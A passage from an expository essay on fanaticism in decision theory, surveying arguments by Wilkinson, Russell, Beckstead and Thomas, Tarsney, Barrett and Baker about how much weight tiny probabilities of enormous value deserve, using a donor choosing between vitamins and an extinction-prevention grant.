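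Someone might turn down the devil's offer because they don't want to live for 10⁶⁹³ years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore give a similar case about saving other people. A raffle has a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers could alter the machine so that, if it starts, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people otherwise. That seems clearly better. The next alteration would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. After 1,000 alterations, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and otherwise nobody is saved. Anyone who thinks this is no better than the original machine must say that at least one alteration was not an improvement, even though each one multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten and at worst loses one life.

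### Scale, Egyptology and Indology

Wilkinson admits that an opponent might reject one of these trades, so he also looks for problems elsewhere in her views. Suppose she says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of any number of lives could never outweigh 286 certain ones. He then asks what she thinks about smaller certain goods.

She might allow that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some large number of lives, say 10¹⁵, outweighs saving one life for sure. Multiplying both numbers of lives by 286 gives her a choice between 286 sure lives and the same chance of saving 2.86 × 10¹⁷. She has already said that no prize at that chance outweighs 286 sure lives, so her ranking reverses even though the two choices differ only in scale.

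She could avoid this dependence on scale by saying that no prize at a one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs any sure good, even a minute of mild pleasure. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no number of lives at the lower probability is better than that minute of pleasure at the higher one.

Dependence on scale seems the easier of the two to accept. Wilkinson argues that each extra life adds the same value, so the larger choice should get the same answer as the smaller one. But someone can accept that premise and still think it reasonable to be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

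Wilkinson's next argument is based on an old objection to judging outcomes by average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether she will be better off than the average person who ever lived, and so partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. That seems absurd, since nothing we do can affect them. Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies fanaticism faces a similar "Egyptology objection".

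The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guest essay in an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates the argument with small tables about a distant planet, but the same method works for an example from Egypt. Suppose a safe option adds one good life for certain, a risky option has a 28 per cent chance of adding four, and we don't know how many good lives there were in a certain Egyptian village.

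| Chance | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives in the village | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option adds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option adds | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the safe option, there is a 28 per cent chance that the total is 1 and a 24 per cent chance that it is 4. The risky option swaps those two chances and leaves the chances of 2 and 3 the same, so it dominates the safe option.

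We can do the same with any probability, including ones far smaller than 28 per cent. For the donor's one-in-a-trillion chance, the village row would need about a trillion possible numbers, spaced 286 apart. The extinction grant would then dominate the vitamins. Wilkinson argues as follows.

1. A dominant option is better.
2. With the right kind of uncertainty about Egypt, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates a sure good.
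3. Lives that we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options.
4. So the long shot is also better when we leave Egypt out, however small its chance of success.

An opponent could reject the third step and let her uncertainty about Egypt influence her. Wilkinson's Indology objection is meant to show that this makes her inconsistent. The Indus Valley Civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BC, and archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. Suppose the donor is uncertain how much good its people's lives contained, and that this is unrelated to whether her grant will succeed. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the extinction grant again dominates the vitamins.

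But she could spend years on research and learn the exact amount. She would then add the same known number to both options. If she thinks a known background makes no difference, she would go back to preferring the vitamins, whatever the number was. So she must choose the extinction grant today, knowing that she would reject it once she learned the amount. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

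In Wilkinson's version, the donor would have to be uncertain about the background by hundreds of trillions of lives. Nobody is that unsure about the Bronze Age, though we might be about life in distant galaxies. But Wilkinson needs only one possible case to show that a theory is inconsistent.

### Russell's objection

The philosopher Jeffrey Russell, building on work by Zachary Goodsell and others, found a contradiction in the Egyptology argument. The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 lives if the first tails comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit.

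Now suppose a separate coin decides whether the game takes place. A heads ticket lets you play only if that coin lands heads, and a tails ticket only if it lands tails. The tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. But suppose people on a distant planet, whom we cannot affect, will also receive whatever the heads ticket pays. The table shows the chance of each total.

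| Total lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We hold the heads ticket | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16, … |
| We hold the tails ticket | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16, … |

The tails ticket gives us a half-chance of 2 lives where the heads ticket gives us a half-chance of none, so the tails ticket is now better by stochastic dominance. A background we cannot affect has made one of two equally good options better than the other. So if fanaticism and stochastic dominance are both true, the principle that unaffected lives never matter is false. But the Egyptology argument uses that principle and stochastic dominance to prove fanaticism.

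Wilkinson responds in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* by weakening the principle. He claims only that unaffected lives should not matter when they are statistically independent of our options. The prize on the distant planet depends on the same coin as our ticket, so the weaker principle does not apply to it. The principle also does not apply to the village, because the risky option succeeds only if the village had no good lives. But it does apply to the Indus Valley case, which is enough for Wilkinson to derive fanaticism again.

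Wilkinson justifies the restriction by pointing out that learning about an independent background always leaves us with the same two options, with the same constant added to each. Russell considered a different restriction, to backgrounds with finitely many possible values. Wilkinson thinks this is too weak, because we can't be certain that nobody in the past, such as Queen Nefertiti, played the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible payoffs. He has found no contradiction in his own version but has not proved that there is none.

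His version also implies much more than fanaticism, since together with stochastic dominance it yields nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save 10 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 21 must therefore reject it. For that person, the argument may be a reason to accept that Egypt can matter.

### Anteriority

Another argument for fanaticism is based on each person's chances instead of total welfare. It uses a principle called Anteriority, under which we should be indifferent between two options if they give every possible person the same chance of existing and the same chance of each level of welfare.

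1. Imagine a lottery with a trillion equally likely results, and a trillion separate groups of 300 possible people.
2. In one version, each result brings a different group into existence. Exactly 300 happy people will exist whatever happens, which on the total view is better than saving 286 similar lives.
3. In another version, a single result creates all the groups, and every other result creates nobody.
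4. Each possible person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a happy life in both versions, so by Anteriority they are equally good.
5. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of 300 trillion lives is better than saving 286 people for certain.

We can repeat the argument with any probability and any sure good, provided that adding enough happy people can always make up the difference.

Tarsney thinks this is the most compelling argument for fanaticism, but it does not convince him. To apply Anteriority, we have to identify the same person in different possible outcomes, and he doubts there is any morally important fact about who would be who. He would rather compare whole outcomes and their probabilities. He also points out that the argument's premises contradict one another when options can have infinitely many outcomes.

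Tarsney gives a counterexample to Anteriority in which a black hole will destroy life on Earth in fifty years. We can build only one of two designs for a spaceship that would let a few people escape. Two theories of physics are equally likely. If one is true, only the first design works, and the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the other is true, only the second design works, and we are almost certainly alone. Each person's chances are the same with either design, so Anteriority requires us to be indifferent. He thinks we may reasonably prefer the second, because intelligent life would then be very likely to survive somewhere.

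This preference seems sensible even though it depends on distant civilisations that we cannot affect. Such dependence is absurd according to the Egyptology objection. Wilkinson's weaker principle permits the preference because the number of other civilisations is connected with which design works. The example therefore counts against Anteriority but gives no reason to reject Wilkinson's argument.

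### Intuitions about small probabilities

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Tarsney describes a choice between a guaranteed utopia lasting hundreds of millions of years and a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future. If we lose the gamble, all life on Earth dies immediately. Fanaticism implies that we should gamble if the better future is good enough.

Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. People seem to treat small probabilities as zero even when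 that is clearly a mistake.

These studies are a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to Dyson's Wager. But they concern probabilities of around 1 per cent, and someone who fully understands how small one in 10¹⁰⁰ is may still find the wager absurd. The studies also weaken part of the case for fanaticism. The devil's trades are attractive because a 0.1 per cent fall in probability seems trivial. If people tend to ignore small probabilities, they may also be wrong to treat that fall as trivial.

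The philosopher Bradley Monton supports the intuition by arguing that we live only once, and no one lives long enough for bets at one in a trillion to average out. This is his answer to the common argument that following expected value gives good results in the long run. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, so fanatical choices could give good results across all of them. This reply works better for independent bets than for the donor's, because humanity can go extinct only once, so her grant is not one of many separate chances to gain the same benefit.

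### The St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game is a more serious problem for fanatics. Its expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value must therefore prefer a ticket for the game to any prize the ticket could win. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic has a similar problem.

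1. Choose any prize *x*₀. By fanaticism, there is a prize *x*₁ so good that a half-chance of it is better than *x*₀ for certain.
2. There is also a prize *x*₂ such that a quarter-chance of it is better than *x*₁ for certain, a prize *x*₃ such that an eighth-chance of it is better than *x*₂ for certain, and so on.
3. Now imagine a ticket with a half-chance of *x*₁, a quarter-chance of *x*₂, an eighth-chance of *x*₃, and so on.
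4. This ticket is at least as good as a quarter-chance of *x*₂ and nothing else, so it is better than *x*₁. For the same reason it is better than *x*₂, *x*₃ and every later prize.
5. So the ticket is better than everything it could pay.

If you and a friend hold such tickets on separate coins, the two tickets are equally good before either is played. But whatever yours pays, you will wish you could swap the payout for your friend's unplayed ticket.

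Tarsney uses this preference to lead a fanatic into a choice that is certain to turn out worse than another she could have made. The prizes on the tickets below are large enough for someone who maximises the expected number of lives, but other fanatics may need larger ones.

| Ticket | Tails on flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blue | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double blue | 8 | 16 | 32 |
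| Green, on a separate coin | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The fanatic must choose between the two blue tickets, which depend on the same coin. If she picks double blue, she will see her prize and can then swap it for a green ticket. She knows she will always swap, because she prefers a green ticket to any finite prize, so choosing double blue means ending up with green. Single blue is better than green, so she picks single blue. But whatever the coin does, she gets half of what she would have got by picking double blue and keeping the prize.

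She could resolve in advance to keep the prize, but Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan can make it rational to act against what she prefers at the time. He thinks her best reply is that no rational agent can avoid every trap of this kind when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The donor's grant either prevents extinction or doesn't, so nobody can set this trap with it. But a fanatic cannot dismiss the St Petersburg game as too unlikely to matter, since she thinks any chance can matter if the prize is large enough.

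### Infinity obsession

Wilkinson defines fanaticism in terms of finite prizes, but Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads to what they call infinity obsession. This is the view that any chance, however small, of an infinite good is better than any guaranteed finite good.

1. By fanaticism, some finite prize at one chance in a trillion is better than saving 286 lives.
2. An infinite prize at the same chance is at least as good as that finite prize.
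3. So an infinite prize at one chance in a trillion is better than saving 286 lives, and the same holds for any other chance and any other finite good.

Given a further, fairly weak assumption, a higher chance of an infinite good is always better than a lower one, whatever finite goods come with it. The donor could then ignore both the 286 children and the 10¹⁷ future people, except to break ties. Her choice would depend on which grant does more to raise the chance of an infinite good, and she has almost no way of finding that out.

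Bostrom has suggested that infinite goods might make little practical difference if whatever best protects humanity's future also gives our descendants the best chance of achieving one. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be true today, but object that infinite goods would still give us strange reasons for what we do. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value. They also imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If those people were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend almost everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia. Each failure would make success look less likely, but they still could not ignore the remaining chance.

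Someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may still not escape these results. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she weighs rival moral theories by expected utility and gives any credence to a fanatical one, her own preferences must be fanatical. They think this might instead be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

### A test for any decision rule

To find out whether a rule for ranking options is fanatical, run these checks.

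1. Choose a sure good and a tiny probability, such as 286 lives and one in a trillion. Work out whether any finite prize at that probability ranks above the sure good.
2. If one does, try larger sure goods and smaller probabilities. If you can always find a large enough prize, the rule is fanatical. Check what it implies about the St Petersburg game and infinite goods.
3. If you find a case where no prize is large enough, start from the sure good and lower the probability in small steps, as the devil does, raising the prize as much as you like each time. If at some step no prize is large enough to be an improvement, the rule is timid. Check whether its rankings change when you multiply every payoff or add lives that nobody can affect.
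4. If every step is an improvement but the last gamble still does not rank above the sure good, the rule is non-transitive.

The table applies the test to three rules.

| Rule | Prize needed to beat 286 sure lives at one in a trillion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply lives saved by probability | More than 2.86 × 10¹⁴ | Fanatical |
| Multiply the square root of lives saved by probability | More than 2.86 × 10²⁶ | Fanatical |
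| Ignore any chance below one in a billion | No prize is large enough | Timid |

The square-root rule is much more cautious than expected value. It gives the vitamins a score of about 17 and the extinction grant a score of about 0.0003, so the donor should buy the vitamins. Even Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives would raise the grant's score only to 1. But the rule is still fanatical, because with 10²⁷ future lives at stake it would require her to fund the grant and let the 286 children die.

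## Choosing how much weight tiny probabilities get

A donor who rejects fanaticism needs a stricter rule than the square-root one, a rule that limits what a tiny chance can be worth however large the prize. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls such rules moderate and argues that nobody has given us a good reason to abandon them. He starts from a choice he calls Long-Shot Utopia:

- A malaria charity will save 1,000 lives for certain.
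- Speculative research has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance (one in a billion billion) of producing a future with 10²⁷ happy lives, and otherwise achieves nothing.

The research is worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁷ = 1 billion lives in expectation, a million times as much as the charity. Barrett thinks we should clearly fund the charity anyway. Most of the rules below also favor the charity here, but their results differ once the case becomes more like the donor's.

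### Bounded utility

One could avoid fanaticism by capping value itself, so that beyond some point extra lives hardly improve the world. Monton objects that we can always imagine more orphans who need help, and that each one's well-being matters as much as the previous one's. Many decision theorists therefore leave value unlimited and cap *utility*, a number that reflects both how good an outcome is and the agent's attitude to risk. Better outcomes always have higher utility, but utility approaches a ceiling without reaching it.

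Suppose utility starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1, and every 100 million lives halve the remaining gap. Saving 1,000 lives then has a utility of about 0.000007. The utopia has a utility of almost 1, so a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of it has an expected utility of only about 10⁻¹⁸, far less than the charity's. The donor's vitamins also have a higher expected utility than her extinction grant, and still would if halving the gap took nearly 200 trillion lives.

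Barrett objects that bounded utility also blocks gambles that are not long shots. In Likely Utopia, the research has a 90 per cent chance of success, and almost anyone would fund it. But suppose utility is capped at 100 and the world is now at 90. Another 1,000 lives would raise it to 99.5, and the utopia would raise it to almost 100.

- Charity: 99.5
- Research: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 90) = 99

He blames this on the world already being close to the ceiling, but the charity wins only because its 1,000 lives close more than nine-tenths of the remaining gap. A defender of bounded functions can avoid this result by choosing one that rises more slowly. If it takes 100 million lives to halve the gap, we should fund the research, and it would take about 332 million certain lives to outweigh a 90 per cent chance of utopia. Every bounded function has a number like this, though a defender may not mind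 if it is large enough.

His second case is harder to avoid. We are almost certainly in a big world, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the world contains only one person. One option helps only if the world is big, and the other only if it is small.

| | Big world | Small world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Lives already there | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| "Big if Big" adds | 10⁶⁰ | 0 |
| "Small if Small" adds | 0 | 1 |

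Under the same function, the 10 billion lives in the big world have already halved the gap 100 times, leaving about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even 10⁶⁰ more lives cannot add more than that. One extra life in the small world adds about 7 × 10⁻⁹, so a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of it is worth about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, nearly 9,000 times as much as the most those 10⁶⁰ lives could add. The function therefore implies that we should prefer a minuscule chance of one extra life to the near-certainty of 10⁶⁰. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical. A function that levels off more slowly would avoid this wrong answer here but still give it in a more populous world.

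Tarsney points out that this effect can also make us favour long shots again. Suppose it takes 10 trillion lives to halve the gap, and humanity already has a 99 per cent chance of surviving to have 10¹⁷ lives. The donor's 286 children then add almost nothing to utility unless humanity dies out early, because if it survives, utility will reach its ceiling without them. That makes the vitamins worth about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and the extinction grant worth 10⁻¹², five times as much. If she had ignored humanity's existing prospects, the vitamins would have seemed 20 times as good as the grant.

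### Ignoring improbable states and outcomes

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith and Monton have recently defended versions of this idea, which is the simplest kind of small-probability discounting. We choose a threshold and ignore any state of the world, or any outcome, whose probability is below it. In Long-Shot Utopia we ignore the utopia, so the research is worth nothing.

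The difficulty is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. If the donor counts "some children survive because of the vitamins" as one outcome, it is almost certain. If she counts each possible list of survivors as a separate outcome, every outcome falls far below any sensible threshold, and she would have to ignore them all. In an even clearer case from Beckstead and Thomas, someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so no outcome would be left to evaluate.

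### Ignoring the tails

Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule by ignoring extreme values instead of improbable outcomes. A value is in an option's right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in its left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold. We then calculate the expected value of what remains and use the tails only to break ties. How the donor lists the survivors no longer matters, because every list of 286 children has the same value.

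People who ignore small probabilities disagree widely about the threshold. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000 and the Marquis de Condorcet one in 144,768, while Monton suggests one in two quadrillion. The chance of utopia falls below all three thresholds, while the donor's one-in-a-trillion chance falls below Buffon's and Condorcet's but not Monton's.

Any exact threshold also looks arbitrary, and it makes the rule timid. Barrett replies that "negligible" is vague in the way that "heap" is. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no slight fall in probability seems to make a chance negligible, but some chances are negligible. He therefore holds that a bigger prize can make up for a slight fall in probability only if neither probability is negligible. This explains why each of the devil's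 trades looks attractive and the last ticket looks terrible. His view is less useful to a donor whose chance lies between Buffon's threshold and Monton's, which differ by a factor of 200 billion.

Barrett finds a bigger problem by changing Long-Shot Utopia so that the utopia has a 1 per cent chance of coming about whatever we do.

| Probability | 0.99 − 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if we fund the charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ + 1,000 |
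| Lives if we fund the research | 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The chance of reaching 10²⁷ lives is now 1 per cent with the charity and very slightly more than 1 per cent with the research. Neither chance is small enough to ignore, so we compare ordinary expected values again, and the research wins by a billion lives to 1,000. It wins only because there is a 1 per cent chance of reaching 10²⁷ lives without it.

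The donor is in this position because humanity may well survive without her grant and may well die out despite it. Neither survival nor extinction is in a tail, so her grant keeps its full value of 100,000 lives, and tail discounting gives her no reason to switch to the vitamins.

Petra Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities will sometimes pay for nothing. Barrett illustrates her objection with two boxes. We can use a threshold of 6 per cent, which is absurdly high but keeps the numbers simple.

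| Probability | 5% | 5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

1. Someone who ignores the tails values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at (0.1 × $1,000) + (0.9 × $10) = $109. If she can have the risky box free, she will pay a little to have the safe one instead.
2. She then learns whether the boxes are in the lucky 10 per cent. If they are, the risky box has an even chance of holding $1 million. If they aren't, it holds $20 and the safe box holds $10.
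3. Either way she now prefers the risky box, and she pays again to swap.

She has paid twice for a box she could have had free. Even if she looks ahead, she will still pay. If she can either buy the safe box now or wait for the news and then take either box free, she will buy the safe box, because she knows she would choose the risky one after the news.

Barrett replies that fanatics are worse off, since in the St Petersburg game they would pay any finite sum to undo a trade they had just paid to make. But that trap arises only in a game with infinitely many possible prizes. The boxes have only three possible results, and research funders often learn how promising a project is before they have to commit, so a donor is much more likely to face Kosonen's trap.

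### Ignoring tiny chances of making a difference

Barrett is most attracted to a rule that ignores tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. We start with a baseline, which is how things would go regardless of our choice. For each possible state of the world, we subtract the baseline from the result of each option, then ignore the tails of these differences. When there is already a 1 per cent chance of utopia, the research makes a difference only in the column with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. We ignore that column, so the charity is again the better choice. Under this rule, with any threshold above one in a trillion, the donor should buy the vitamins, whatever humanity's prospects are without her.

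Because we subtract the baseline, the number of good lives in ancient Egypt cannot matter. Barrett thinks this fits the idea behind the Egyptology objection better than Wilkinson's principle does. Wilkinson's principle applies only when the background is independent of our options. It might not be, because some unknown fact about physics or human nature might have affected the Egyptians' lives and might also affect how our grant turns out.

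The rule conflicts with stochastic dominance. In the Egyptian village example, if a 28 per cent chance were small enough to ignore, we would have to choose the safe option even though it is dominated, because we would look only at what each option adds. Barrett accepts this and finds dominance less compelling once we see, as in Russell's example, that adding each of two equally good tickets to the same background can make one total dominate the other.

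Pietro Cibinel objects that a person's baseline changes as she makes choices. Barrett gives a version of this objection with three tickets, for which we can keep the 6 per cent threshold.

- Cold: $1 million for certain
- Medium: a 95 per cent chance of $1 million, and $50 for certain
- Hot: a 90 per cent chance of $1 million, and $100 for certain

Someone who holds Cold will pay to swap it for Medium, since she ignores the 5 per cent chance of losing $1 million and sees only a gain of $50. Medium is now her baseline, and she pays to swap it for Hot for the same reason. But her chance of $1 million is 10 percentage points higher with Cold than with Hot, too large a difference to ignore, so she pays a third time to return to Cold. On her deathbed she would likewise accept the devil's trades one at a time, then pay to get the first ticket back. Barrett admits that a vague threshold does not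 help with this. Kosonen's boxes are also a problem for this rule, because subtracting the baseline makes no difference for someone who starts with nothing.

The rule also makes a donor's decision depend on whether she gives alone. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion. A donor giving $1 million by herself ignores her one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and buys vitamins. If she and 9,999 others each put $1 million into a common fund, and their effects add up, the fund could cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. That is above the threshold, so the fund's managers should spend all $10 billion on preventing extinction, even though each donor alone would have been right to refuse to spend her own $1 million that way.

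### Comparing options percentile by percentile

Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that needs no baseline and still rules out long shots. It lists each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the two lists at every percentile. One option is better if it is ahead over a large enough part of the range and the other is ahead over only a tiny part, however large the other's lead is there. With a 1 per cent chance of utopia in the background, the charity is ahead by 1,000 lives everywhere except in a slice 10⁻¹⁸ wide. The vitamins are ahead of the extinction grant everywhere except in a slice one trillionth wide. The rule therefore favours the charity and the vitamins, provided the threshold for a tiny part is larger than those slices.

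But Tarsney proves that any rule this thorough ranks some options in a circle. A rule is thorough in his sense if some improvement to every possible outcome is always better than some tiny shift in probability, no matter how good the outcome that becomes more likely. We can see the problem by pretending that one chance in four is tiny. The table shows how many people each option saves in four equally likely states.

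| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At each step we save one more person in every state, then four fewer in a single state. B saves more people than A in three states and fewer in only one, so on this rule B is better than A. For the same reason, C is better than B, D is better than C, and A is better than D. With a trillion equally likely states, we can do the same with chances of one in a trillion, saving a trillion fewer people in one state at a time.

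We could avoid the circle by denying that we should prefer a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, or by claiming that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it. Tarsney finds both moves even less plausible than accepting the circle. But he allows that the circles can be very long. If someone ignores only chances below one in a trillion, her preferences need not contain a circle shorter than a trillion steps, so she would be hard to exploit. However, if she had to choose from all the options in a circle at once, she would think each was worse than some other option, and the rule would not determine which to choose.

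### Risk aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak allows people to give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes without capping utility. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of saving 10 lives is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 lives, compared with an expected value of 5. In Long-Shot Utopia, with utility equal to the number of lives, the research is worth (10⁻¹⁸)² × 10²⁷ = 10⁻⁹ lives, which is less than the charity is worth.

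The rule is still fanatical, though, because it would favor the research if more than 10³⁹ lives were at stake. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this kind of risk aversion prevents fanaticism only if utility has a ceiling or *r* treats small probabilities as practically zero, and the latter is tail discounting again.

Risk aversion also loses its effect when the prize might come about anyway. With a 1 per cent chance of utopia in the background, the research adds

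[(0.01 + 10⁻¹⁸)² − 0.01²] × 10²⁷ ≈ 20 million lives,

and the charity still adds 1,000. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, the donor's extinction grant is worth about 198,000 lives, almost twice its expected value. She gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, and so far extinction has been the worst.

Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk-averse longtermists may have to prefer hastening extinction to preventing it, because humanity might survive into a future full of misery. Suppose a good long future is worth +100, a miserable one −100 and extinction 0, and that if we survive, the chance of the good future is 60 per cent.

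- Expected value of surviving: (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20
- Value of surviving with *r*(*p*) = *p*²: −100 + (0.6² × 200) = −28

An expected value maximiser should prefer that humanity survives, but this risk-averse person should prefer extinction unless the chance of a good future is above about 71 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that future lives will on average be well worth living does not avoid this result, because the average here is already positive. A donor who adopts risk aversion because long shots seem reckless could therefore have to favour extinction, which is far more disturbing than backing long shots.

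### Permitting a range of attitudes

Tarsney concludes that rationality does not require a single attitude to tiny probabilities. On his view, Constrained Permissivism, a reasonable person may give them a great deal of weight or very little, within limits. She may not be fully fanatical, because that leads to choices that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. She also may not ignore tiny probabilities as thoroughly as quantile discounting does, because that leads to circular preferences. She may cap her utility at any level, provided better outcomes always have higher utility, and she may have no settled preference between a safe option and a long shot.

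In Long-Shot Utopia, she may therefore fund either project. She should choose the research if her utility rises steadily until far beyond 10²⁷ lives, and the charity if it levels off much earlier. She can follow expected value through any finite list of options, but she cannot always follow a thorough rule against long shots, because such a rule ranks the options on some finite lists in a circle.

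A donor who leaves some preferences unsettled seems open to exploitation. Suppose she has no preference between the extinction grant and a vitamin programme that saves 286 children, or between the grant and a smaller programme that saves 280. She turns down the larger programme to keep the grant available, and then chooses the smaller programme. Tarsney avoids this by treating preferences as intentions about future choices. Nobody may intend a course of action dominated by another she could have taken. So if the donor turns down the larger programme, she must rule out the smaller one, though she may still choose the grant.

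Constrained Permissivism has several drawbacks. Anyone who accepts it must give up Anteriority and grant that it can be reasonable to trade a guaranteed excellent future for a tiny chance of an even better one, which many people consider plainly irrational. Others object that a rational person must be able to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. A donor deciding whether to buy vitamins or prevent extinction also learns only that she may do either. Tarsney thinks the donor's uncertainty about parts of the universe she cannot affect would narrow her choices considerably in practice.

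### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Few people are certain which moral theory is true. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines a popular method for making choices despite this uncertainty, which MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord have developed most fully. We score each option by the strength of the moral reasons for it on each theory, multiply each score by our confidence in that theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. One of Baker's examples shows how a theory we barely believe can determine which option we choose.

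| | Moderate theory (99.999% confidence) | Fanatical theory (0.001% confidence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

Suppose the donor is 99 per cent confident that a one-in-a-trillion chance should get no weight, and 1 per cent confident in expected value theory. If we measure the strength of reasons in lives under both theories, the vitamins score 286 and the grant scores 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. She should fund the grant unless her confidence in expected value theory is below about 0.29 per cent.

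We can generalise the example to show why any credence at all in such a theory makes her fanatical.

1. She has some confidence, however slight, in a theory on which utility has no ceiling.
2. On that theory, a large enough prize makes a long shot better than a sure good by as large a margin as we like.
3. On a theory that ignores the long shot, the sure good is ahead only by its own value, however large the prize becomes.
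4. So when she weights the margins by her confidence, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot win.
5. The same holds for every sure good and every probability, so her own choices are fanatical.

Infinite stakes are an even worse problem, because they can leave an option's expected value undefined. This happens when someone has some credence in a theory on which the option is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad.

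MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that whatever solves fanaticism for ordinary uncertainty will probably solve it here. Baker finds none of the leading solutions satisfactory. We cannot cap every theory's scores, because the total view has no cap, and anyone who gives that view any credence has to use its uncapped scores. Buchak's risk weighting also fails if it leaves every probability above zero. If it treats small probabilities as zero, it faces the objections to ignoring them, such as Yoaav Isaacs's complaint that a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom would count as a guaranteed penny.

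A more promising remedy is to convert the scores into utilities with a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the fanatical theory's score of 1,000,000 becomes about 100, and the first option wins by about 10 to 5. But this also hides real differences in the stakes. Suppose we are 49 per cent confident in a theory that gives one option 100,000, and 51 per cent confident in a theory that gives another option 10,000. Both scores become about 100, so we should choose the second option, although far more seems to depend on the first. We may also be unsure whether to be averse to moral risk at all. If we weigh that question by the same method, the approach without a ceiling may win because its scores will again be much higher.

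Some philosophers think we may disregard any possibility we know to be false, even if we give it some small credence. That might let us dismiss Pascal's mugger, but Baker argues that we do not know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. For any ordinary theory, we can describe another that recommends the same acts for the same reasons, but on which everything matters a million times more. We cannot tell the two apart by arguing about cases or explanations.

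Another proposal rescales the theories so that those we find equally likely have equal influence. Baker imagines someone who finds Singer's view of famine relief and Dudeism equally likely. Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*, mainly teaches people to take it easy, so the proposal would give her as much reason to go bowling as to save lives. Equal influence stops fanatical theories from dominating her decisions, but only by ignoring how much is at stake according to each theory.

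Other methods avoid the problem by not adding up scores. We could act on the theory we find most likely, or we could imagine a parliament where each theory gets seats in proportion to our confidence in it and the delegates bargain over what to do. Acting on the most likely theory helps the donor only if that theory is not fanatical, and it could require her to ignore a 49 per cent chance that she is doing something terrible. A parliament seems better suited to her case, since its delegates might agree to divide her $1 million.

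### How the rules compare

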